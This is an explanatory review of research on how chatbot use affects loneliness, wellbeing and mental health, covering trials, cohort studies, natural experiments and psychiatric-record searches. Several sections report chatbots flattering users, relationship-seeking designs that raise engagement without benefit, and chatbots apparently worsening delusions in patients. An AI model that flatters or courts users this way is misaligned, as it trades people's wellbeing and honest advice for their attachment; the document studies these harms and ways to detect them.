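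The relationship-seeking versions increased wanting but did not measurably improve psychosocial health, as assessed by questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. They changed emotional health by 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health by 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether they would have been better off without one. People who discussed personal topics finished the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the personal group had not changed, so the personal conversations may have failed to provide a benefit rather than directly caused harm.

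A company relying on complaints would have learned almost none of this. Participants had a "Report Harm" button during every conversation but used it only for technical problems. At the end, 93% said they had enjoyed the study.

### Why first-session ratings mislead

Developers usually train chatbots on people's reactions to single, short conversations. In this trial, the relationship-seeking versions had their largest lead in the first session, so testing only that session would have overstated their lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Counting how often people return would not correct this overestimate, because people may return because they want to use a chatbot, not only because they like it.

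Nothing in the first session suggested that people would come to like the formal versions, either, so a developer who dropped those versions after a short test would never find out. The moderately relationship-seeking version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 commercial and open models. They found that models had become more relationship-seeking since 2023 and that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to the version people found most engaging.

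The appeal of flattery seems to last longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that was flattering, neutral or challenging, and the rest had no assigned chatbot. The dilemmas involved possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the flattering version from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found it more helpful throughout.

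Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism. This trial compared it with a neutral version, for which Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove any validating language from each reply. The difference between the two groups therefore comes from added flattery rather than from users' dislike of being disagreed with.

By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people and did not feel significantly less understood by them. The researchers suggest that friends seemed less satisfying by comparison once a chatbot had offered nearly as much understanding with no effort. The people without a chatbot did not fill in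 the weekly surveys, so it is unclear how their satisfaction compares with that of either chatbot group.

A user who noticed such a small fall would more naturally blame her friends than a chatbot that seemed to listen well, and she would probably choose the chatbot again. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to keep using the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

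### Advice that people follow without benefit

A single conversation with a chatbot could do harm or good if people act on its advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They discussed either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in the comparison group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even when the advice was hard to reverse or had serious consequences, more than 60% said they had followed it.

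Straight after the conversation, these participants' wellbeing was slightly lower than that of the people who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up, it was about the same. In both groups, people who had followed the advice felt better than people who had not. Perhaps people who were ready to make a change were both more likely to act on the advice and more likely to improve.

The trial also shows how misleading individual stories can be. In every group, about 6% to 8% of participants had become clearly more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. More than 100 people therefore got worse in the weeks after asking a chatbot for personal advice, and any of them could sincerely have blamed it. Without the comparison group, no one would know that people who had talked about gardening or football got worse just as often. Likewise, many of those who followed the advice would have credited it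 with an improvement that had other causes.

These results apply to one conversation with unusually careful safeguards. A separate program checked each reply and replaced any that looked harmful before participants saw it. Without this check, about 1% of participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when users receive bad advice.

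### What the chatbot is compared with

Most of these trials, including a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, compared one use of a chatbot with another. That trial is the source of the correlations between ChatGPT use and social contact described earlier. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Because every group used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

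People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even after adjusting for their loneliness and dependence at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. The assigned conditions had small, mixed effects. People told to discuss personal topics became a little lonelier than people who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users did better than text users who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT. However, voice users tended to talk for longer, and comparing only people with equal usage partly undoes the randomisation.

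Three smaller trials did include people without a chatbot, and what those people did instead may have affected the results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave students the app Flourish, in which a chatbot named Sunnie suggests activities such as journaling or complimenting someone. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which students chatted daily with a caring chatbot called Sam, texted another student or wrote one sentence in a journal. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day.

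| Trial | Chatbot compared with | People | Length | Effect of the chatbot on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | A waiting list | 486 | 6 weeks | Fell slightly faster |
| UBC | A daily sentence in a journal, or texting a fellow student | 296 | 2 weeks | No better than the journal, worse than texting |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No clear effect |

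Students with the Flourish app also reported more positive feelings, resilience and belonging than those on the waiting list, but they did not become less depressed, anxious or stressed. Most of the p-values for the benefits were between 0.02 and 0.05, so several would be doubtful after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

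The waiting list is a bigger problem because students who receive a new app may feel better just from the attention or from expecting to improve, whereas students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. In the trials that instead gave the comparison group a daily activity, such as a journal or a word game, the chatbot did not reduce loneliness any more than the activity did. The design of the apps could also explain why the results differed, because Sunnie urges students to contact other people, while Sam mainly listened and sympathised. Comparing Flourish with a similar app that has no chatbot would help separate these explanations.

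Sam did improve students' moods compared with the journal. As with the relationship-seeking chatbots, users felt better straight away but showed no lasting gain on the measured outcome. Texting a randomly chosen first-year student reduced loneliness by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, even though Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. A student could have rated every conversation with Sam highly for how it made her feel and still been as lonely after two weeks as before.

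### Two weeks without AI

A chatbot could make people lonelier just by replacing some of their conversations with other people, if those conversations reduce loneliness more than talking to the chatbot does. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* tested this in mid-2026 by adapting the social media experiments described in the previous section. The trial included 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI. It randomly assigned 306 of them to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to stop for one day.

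A browser extension blocked 36 websites offering AI assistants and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including ones sent from a phone. The extension could have missed use of a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had broken the rules. Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% had followed the rules fully.

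The table compares changes in the two groups and gives p-values before any correction for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if giving up AI had no effect.

| | Effect of 14 days without AI (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the trial | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
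| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | 0.576 |

Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general psychological wellbeing. The increase in time spent socialising was also not significant on average, although the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

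These people had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks rather than company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Relationships and personal reflection made up 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Loneliness probably fell because, without AI, participants went back to asking other people practical questions. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. About 8% of those who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 19% described seeking more interaction in general.

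A loss like this is almost impossible to detect from complaints. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to cook lentils gets a good answer and has nothing to report. If she later notices that she is lonely, she still has no reason to attribute it to that question or the many others she used to ask her mother. Even after two weeks without AI, 42% of participants described little or no change in their social interactions, about the same share as described an improvement.

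People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer saw larger falls in loneliness when they stopped (p = 0.021), but the size of the fall was not related to how many hours a day they used AI (p = 0.965). Over the years, long-term users may have got into the habit of asking AI in more of the situations where they once asked a person. But early adopters may also differ from later users in their jobs or social lives, which could affect how they respond to a break.

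### How firm the loneliness result is

The main result is fairly uncertain. A p-value of 0.028 for an effect of 0.10 SD implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers preregistered separate predictions about loneliness and mood, and tested each at the usual 5% threshold. If they had split that threshold evenly between the two, the loneliness result would have narrowly missed the 2.5% cutoff. They also planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 SD, and when a trial of that size finds a smaller effect, the estimate is more likely to be too high.

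The larger figure at the follow-up does not show that the benefit grew. Its confidence interval is wider and overlaps heavily with the first one. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and the losses were uneven:

14-day group: 233 of 306 remained (76%)

one-day group: 209 of 319 remained (66%)

Dropout could bias the result if, for example, people who felt worse without AI were more likely to leave. To cancel the whole effect of 0.16 SD, the 24% missing from the 14-day group would have to be about 0.7 SD lonelier than those who remained (0.16 / 0.24), if dropouts in the one-day group were just like the people who stayed. A gap that large seems unlikely, but a much smaller one would make the result statistically insignificant. The researchers adjusted statistically for missing answers, which works only if their information about the dropouts captures why they left.

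As in the Facebook experiments, participants knew what they had given up, and this may have influenced their answers, although the comparison group's one-day break reduces this problem a little. Mood also did not improve, which counts against the 14-day group just giving flattering answers or being cheerful about earning up to $80 for staying away.

The follow-up shows why self-reports need checking against usage records. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI much less than the others. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT usage records, the difference was in the same direction but far from statistically significant. Some of the reported drop may have been in the use of other assistants, but participants may also have overestimated how much their habits had changed.

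The volunteers also differ from ordinary users. The researchers screened 7,900 people, and 1,250 met all the conditions. One condition was being willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the people who rely on it most. OpenAI helped pay participants through a research grant, but it had no role in the design or analysis and is unlikely to have welcomed this result.

The trial is good evidence that everyday AI use can slightly reduce contact with other people, and moderate evidence that it makes some users lonelier. The evidence would be much stronger if a second trial found a similar effect on loneliness with fewer dropouts.

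### What people lose when they stop

Giving up AI may not be good for people overall, even if it makes them less lonely. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers recruited 11 frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days. The participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The researchers excluded one person who broke the rules and interviewed the other ten.

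Participants found the break frustrating. Searching the web now seemed laborious, and several misjudged how long a task would take without help. An English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime to prepare materials. Others postponed tasks until the study ended or accepted a lower standard, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English.

This may explain why the larger trial found no significant change in working time. People can work the same hours but get less done or do worse work, and the trial did not measure the amount or quality of their work. Participants may also have saved their hardest jobs for after the trial. One student in the diary study said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment that week, so both studies may be missing the people whom giving up chatbots would affect most.

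Some participants were reluctant to ask other people for help. One feared being called a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. But when they had to ask during the break, some found people more helpful than the chatbot. This fits the larger trial's finding that social contact increased.

Participants also valued understanding their own reasoning better and feeling that the results were more their own when they did the work themselves. All of them said that relying on language models had held back their skills, and a junior developer said he "can't even catch a bug". A study of ten people cannot show how common such losses are, and this one did not test participants' skills. Still, the break revealed a dependence that would have been easy to overlook while the tools were working.

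### What each design can and cannot detect

Trials that assign use can show what a particular feature does, because everything else about the chatbot stays the same. They are much less suited to detecting harms that build up over years. Five or ten minutes a day for a month is a small dose, and many participants already used chatbots. About half of the people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had been using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. If the effect on loneliness depends on years of use, as results from the deactivation trial tentatively suggest, a four-week trial would miss most of it. People who have never used a chatbot are also becoming harder to find.

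Withdrawal reaches long-term users, but it removes everything the chatbot does at once:

effect of stopping = harm removed − benefit lost

Suppose ChatGPT makes one user 0.3 SD lonelier by replacing conversations with colleagues, and 0.2 SD less lonely by keeping her company in the evenings. When she stops using it, her loneliness falls by 0.1 SD. Another user, for whom ChatGPT replaces only a few conversations and provides no company, might improve by the same 0.1 SD. Both would have the same result in the trial, although the first would do better with a chatbot that kept her company without replacing those conversations than with none. Opposing effects may also explain why the trial found no effect on mood, since frustration like that recorded in the diaries could have cancelled out an improvement.

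Stopping also differs from never having started. A person who gives up AI for two weeks has to rely on skills she may have neglected and meet deadlines that her employer set assuming she would have its help. Some of the benefit she loses would return as she adjusted, so a short trial could make AI look more valuable than it is. A short trial could also make AI look less valuable than it is, because a break may be pleasant partly because it is temporary, like a holiday from e-mail.

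A third option would avoid several of these problems. A company could randomly give some of its long-term users a version of the chatbot that flatters them less, or one that sometimes suggests asking a friend, and follow both groups for a year. Nobody would have to give up the chatbot, so the trial could include people who would refuse to stop using it for $40 a week.

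## Cohorts, health records and natural experiments for long-term outcomes

Even a year-long trial would miss a harm that takes five or twenty years to appear. Medical researchers have found such harms before, including a famous case in which the people who fell ill had never taken the drug that harmed them.

### How doctors linked DES to cancer

In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. It reached between five and ten million pregnant women and their fetuses worldwide, according to Arizona State University's *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. In the late 1960s, Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, began treating young women with vaginal cancer. The hospital had no record before 1966 of this cancer in a woman under 50. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalls in UChicago Medicine's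 *The DES saga*. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient mentioned that her mother had taken DES while pregnant, so the doctors asked the other patients whether their mothers had taken it too.

Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, published in 1971. In this design, researchers compare people who have an illness with similar people who do not, and look for differences in their pasts. For each of eight patients aged 15 to 22, the team found four women without the cancer who had been born at the same hospital within five days of the patient. They then interviewed the mothers of all 40 women about their pregnancies, including drugs, smoking, X-rays, bleeding and earlier miscarriages.

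| | Took DES | Did not take DES |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers of the 8 patients | 7 | 1 |
| Mothers of the 32 other women | 0 | 32 |

Each patient and her four matches form a group of five. In seven of the eight groups, exactly one mother had taken DES, and every time it was the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, any of the five would have been equally likely to be the one who took it:

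chance of this result = (1/5)⁷ = 1 in 78,125

The patients' mothers were also more likely to have had bleeding or earlier miscarriages. Doctors often prescribed DES for these problems, so the team expected this pattern if DES was the cause. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned the drug for pregnant women the same year, and later studies confirmed the link.

No patient could have reported this harm as a side effect, because her exposure had ended before she was born. The first symptom was prolonged bleeding, which doctors took for a menstrual problem. Her mother knew about the DES pills but had no reason to connect them with her daughter's tumour some twenty years later. One patient supplied an important clue, but it helped only because her doctors were already trying to explain a cluster of a very rare cancer. If DES had caused a few extra cases of depression, probably nobody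 would have looked for an explanation.

Loneliness and loss of skill are also common among people who have never used a chatbot, so doctors are unlikely to notice a cluster of cases. Researchers can look for such harms in several other ways.

| Design | How it works | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-control study | Starts with ill people and looks back | Rare, distinctive harms | People misremember what they did |
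| Cohort study | Follows people who use AI to different degrees | Common harms that develop slowly | People choose how much to use AI, and many drop out |
| Record search | Uses notes that doctors write anyway | Rare, serious harms | Doctors write down only what they learn |
| Natural experiment | Uses an outside event that changes people's access to AI | Separating cause from symptom | Suitable events may be rare or brief |

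### A year with AI companions

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. They surveyed 1,182 American adults, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They asked six questions about wellbeing, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging. They also asked how intensively people used the app, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it.

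People who used Character.AI intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those who used it more at the follow-up had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing the year before. They also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues think that the chatbots may displace human contact, and estimated the effect of this by multiplying two links:

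1 SD more intensive use went with 0.17 SD less time with people

1 SD more time with people went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD

An effect of 0.02 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to about the 49th. The estimates do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that lower in-person contact is the main explanation for the link between chatbot use and wellbeing. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, a difference of 0.06 SD remained. This difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.074), but it was more than twice as large as the part that in-person contact explained.

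The order of events is also unclear, because the researchers measured in-person contact only at the follow-up, in the same survey as wellbeing and current chatbot use. A user might have fallen out with her friends, become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot for company. Use at the start of the year had no clear direct link with wellbeing at the end. The researchers also simulated how much people might have used the app between the two surveys, and the link between use and wellbeing grew weaker the more weight they gave to early use. This could be because recent use does the most harm, or because unhappy people use chatbots more. These results are therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots cause unhappiness.

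Zhang and colleagues also point out that when a user sees less of her friends, they lose her company too. A study of users alone would miss this loss, and one that compared users with their friends would underestimate the harm, because the friends would also be worse off.

### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Lonely people may seek out chatbots, so researchers try to establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. If they measure both at least twice, they can test whether use in January predicts a rise in loneliness by June, and whether loneliness in January predicts a rise in use.

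Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, they found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

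Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* that studies following adolescents over time are especially scarce. They describe a study of 3,843 Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. It is probably the best completed cohort on this question. The researchers surveyed participants only twice, so they could have missed harms that appear quickly and fade, or that take many years to develop.

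More frequent surveys allow researchers to compare each person with herself over time. Suppose a shy user always scores two points higher on loneliness than other people. Those two points cancel out when researchers compare months when she uses a chatbot heavily with months when she uses it lightly. Lasting traits like shyness therefore cannot explain a difference in loneliness between those months, but a temporary event can, such as a divorce that makes her both lonelier and more inclined to use a chatbot.

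Comparing siblings rules out another set of explanations, because they usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If the sibling who uses chatbots more is also lonelier, the family's income cannot be the reason. But the siblings may have differed in other ways before either used a chatbot.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study in the United States would suit both comparisons. It recruited 11,878 children aged 9 and 10 and kept about 85% to 90% of them in its early waves, according to *Negative Urgency Mediates the Effect of Family Conflict on Cannabis Positive Expectancy*, which used its data. Recruitment ended years before ChatGPT existed, so the study recorded participants' mental health before any of them could have used it. The study also includes many twins and other siblings. Researchers would still need detailed records of participants' chatbot use.

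Such research matters because many young people already use chatbots for mental health advice. In a national survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a fifth of American adolescents and young adults reported doing so. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* recommends surveying young users often enough to catch short-term changes in their suicide risk, and recording whether they get treatment, since a chatbot could delay treatment even if their symptoms stay the same.

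### Unreliable memories, changing models and missing people

Cohort studies often rely on people's memory of how much they used a chatbot. Even if their mistakes are random, they make a harm look smaller:

effect per reported hour = effect per true hour × share of the variation in reported hours that is real

Suppose each extra hour a day makes people 0.10 SD lonelier, and half of the variation in reported hours is random error. The study would then find an effect of only 0.05 SD per hour.

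Participants can avoid this problem by downloading their chat history and giving it to the researchers. However, only about half of the people in the trial that paid users to give up AI shared their ChatGPT records, and people with the most embarrassing conversations have the most reason to refuse. More might agree to share only the times of their messages, which would measure hours accurately but would not show what they used the chatbot for. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, a six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, asked separately about conversation, advice, programming, translation and other uses.

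The chatbots also change. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) warns that findings can become outdated within months. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 would have talked to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and a study that treated these as one product would average their effects. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had changed its models during their study. Companies could solve this by publishing the date of every change. If they don't, researchers could send each chatbot the same test messages every week and keep the replies.

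The most serious problem is often that participants drop out. Zhang and colleagues lost 63% of theirs, mostly because people had stopped using the website that recruited them. Those who came back had been less happy at the start than those who did not, and had used Character.AI less intensively. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but this comparison is misleading because the first figure includes everyone who later dropped out. Part of the fall is due to the loss of these happier participants.

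The team adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, but the adjustment cannot account for what happened to people after the first survey. A user who became psychotic or died during the year would not have answered the second survey. Health records can fill some of these gaps because they do not depend on the person replying.

### Outages, launches and withdrawals

In a natural experiment, something changes people's access to a product for reasons unrelated to how they are doing. Facebook, for example, reached different colleges at different times. AI companies often create natural experiments unintentionally.

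When a chatbot fails for an afternoon, researchers can compare programmers' or translators' output in those hours with their output at the same time in other weeks. An afternoon is much too short to affect loneliness, but repeating the comparison over several years could reveal a loss of skill. If people's output fell further with each outage, they might be losing the ability to work without the chatbot, or they might just be giving it more of their work. Italy had a longer interruption in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. But people could get around the block, so researchers could not assume that everyone had stopped using ChatGPT.

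Staggered launches allow longer comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI began giving paying users in most countries, but not at first in the UK or the EU, a version of ChatGPT that remembered more of their past conversations. Researchers could compare how psychosis admissions changed in the United States and the UK over the following weeks. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached both countries that month, so its effects would mostly cancel out. But any extra cases due to memory would probably be too few to detect against the normal variation in admissions. A company could run a much better test by releasing a new feature to randomly chosen users first.

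The replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025 allows another comparison, because only paying users got the model back. With usage logs, researchers could check whether late-night use changed differently among paying and free users. The two groups differ in other ways, but this matters less if researchers compare each group with its own past. They would have to follow both groups for months, because grief over losing the model could hide any early benefit from less flattery.

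Sometimes researchers can only compare people before and after they chose to start using an AI product. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika. The researchers compared these users' Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned using it, and with posts from similar users. The Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. People wrote these posts at the time, so the study did not rely on memory. However, a breakup could lead someone both to download Replika and to write sadder posts, and matching similar users may not rule this out.

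### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80% power. These choices correspond to two numbers from the bell curve, 1.96 and 0.84. For an average, such as a loneliness score, a simple comparison of two equal groups requires:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect in SD)²

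Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD with 80% power requires 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570, people per group. Halving the effect quadruples that number. If 63% of participants drop out, as in the Character.AI study, each group needs about 4,200 people at the start. If that study's 439 remaining participants were split evenly into heavier and lighter users, it would have 80% power only for differences of about 0.27 SD or more.

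For an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a psychiatric admission, the number depends on how common it is in each group (p₁ and p₂):

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose chatbot use doubles a risk from 1 to 2 per 1,000. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 people per group. Only about 24 people in one group and 47 in the other would have the event. If the risk rose by 10% instead of doubling, each group would need about 1.6 million people.

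The trials in the previous section had at most a few thousand participants, so they could not have detected a rare harm like this. Researchers need fewer participants if they study people at high risk, and *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* suggests following adolescents who have been in a psychiatric unit. Researchers can also use health records, which already cover millions of people. However, a large sample cannot show on its own that chatbots caused the harm, because the same link would appear if becoming ill led people to use chatbots more.

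### Searches of psychiatric records

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of psychiatric services in a region with about 1.4 million residents. They searched more than ten million notes, including for twenty common misspellings of "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", according to PsyPost's *New research links use of ChatGPT to worsened psychiatric symptoms*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that seemed to get worse.

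*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched for AI-related words in the notes of patients with a psychotic disorder at a medical centre in Tennessee. Two raters decided whether a chatbot had made the psychosis worse.

| | Central Denmark | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose records were covered | Nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
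| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Harm counted | Any mental illness that seemed to get worse | Psychosis that seemed to get worse |
| Patients affected | 38 | 28 |
| Rate per 10,000 patients | 7 | 1.3 |

The Danish rate is about five times as high, but the two studies counted different harms in different kinds of patients. Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI's estimate does not really confirm their rate, which is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years rather than of ChatGPT users in a single week.

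Of the 28 patients in Tennessee, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose notes mentioned a harmless use of AI, such as looking up recipes. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots, or doctors may ask new patients more about how they spend their time. The raters thought a chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3.

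Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The time after the release makes up about 57% of the study period, so a steady rate would have produced about 16 cases in it. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the excess, but so could increases in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness. Neither search establishes that chatbots caused any of the harm.

Searching notes also finds a harm only if a doctor has noticed it and connected it to a chatbot. The 19-year-old who called his chatbot Noah would have been missed if a support worker had not found out about it. For this reason, Østergaard thinks his group found only "the tip of the iceberg".

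The simplest improvement would be to ask every psychiatric patient the same few questions about chatbot use and record the answers, including those of patients who seem unaffected. Researchers could then compare users with non-users, which neither search properly allowed. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking patients about chatbot use routinely. In *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users*, Morrin plans to use anonymised London records to study which patients use chatbots, how they use them and whether this use appears linked to psychotic symptoms.

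### How the FDA looks for drug harms that nobody reports

In 2007, the US Congress told the FDA to create a system for finding drug harms without waiting for reports. The result, called Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016. It works roughly like this:

1. Insurers and health systems put their records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays into a common format.
2. The FDA turns a question into a computer program. It might ask how often people who start a drug have a heart attack within 90 days, compared with people who start a similar drug.
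3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers.
4. The organisations send back mostly summary totals, so patients' full records stay where they are.
5. The FDA combines the results and investigates further if they suggest a problem.

An insurer pays for both the prescription and the treatment for the heart attack, so its records contain both even if no patient or doctor suspects the drug.

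This kind of surveillance can also show that complaints exaggerate a danger. After the FDA approved a blood thinner called dabigatran in 2010, it received many reports of serious bleeding. It checked the records in Sentinel's pilot and found that patients starting the older drug warfarin had bled about twice as often. Doctors had known about bleeding from warfarin for decades, so they may seldom have reported it. The FDA's comparison did not fully adjust for differences between the patients. A later study of older Americans found that dabigatran carried a lower risk of bleeding in the brain than warfarin but a higher risk of bleeding in the gut.

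### What a system for AI would need

Copying Sentinel would be difficult because no organisation has both AI usage data and health records. To find out which ChatGPT users later went to hospital, someone would have to link OpenAI's data to hospital records.

The companies would not need to hand over conversations. For a basic system, they would need to provide:

- when each person used the chatbot and for how long
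- which model version they used, and whether features such as memory or voice were on
- their approximate age
- which version they received in any randomised test

The last item would be especially valuable because linking these tests to health records would turn them into long-term safety trials, if the versions stayed different for long enough.

The safest way to link the data would be to recruit volunteers who agree to share both their usage logs and their health records. Detecting a doubling in an outcome's rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000 people would take about 47,000 volunteers, half in each group. A cheaper alternative would compare weekly totals of chatbot use and hospital admissions in each region, without identifying anyone. But if both rose in the same region, researchers could not tell whether the people in hospital were the ones using chatbots.

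A health agency could run the system, since it has experience with medical records and confidentiality. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute knows more about AI models, and a university might win volunteers' trust more easily. The companies could do much of the computing, but outside researchers should control the results, as they did in Meta's election experiment.

### Cost, privacy and false alarms

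A basic cohort study can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues paid participants $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, about $9,100 in total, not counting staff and other costs. Following tens of thousands of people for a decade would cost far more, so it makes sense to start with existing records and a few extra questions in clinics, and to build a larger system only if these reveal a possible problem.

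Privacy is a more serious objection. Even without the conversations, a log showing that someone talked to a companion chatbot every night until four in the morning is highly personal, and linking it to psychiatric records makes a leak more damaging. Keeping the data in separate places and releasing only totals reduces the risk, but someone still has to match the records. The remaining risk is a good reason to rely on volunteers, although they may differ from those who refuse, and people with paranoid delusions are especially unlikely to agree.

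False alarms will occur. If researchers compare five chatbots on 20 health outcomes, about five of the 100 comparisons will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. A premature warning could do harm, since some patients in the Danish records used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Researchers should confirm any apparent harm in separate data before acting on it.

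Researchers can also check the method with an illness that chatbots are very unlikely to cause, such as appendicitis. If heavy users appear to have more appendicitis as well as more psychosis, the comparison probably reflects some other difference between the groups, such as how often people in each group go to hospital.
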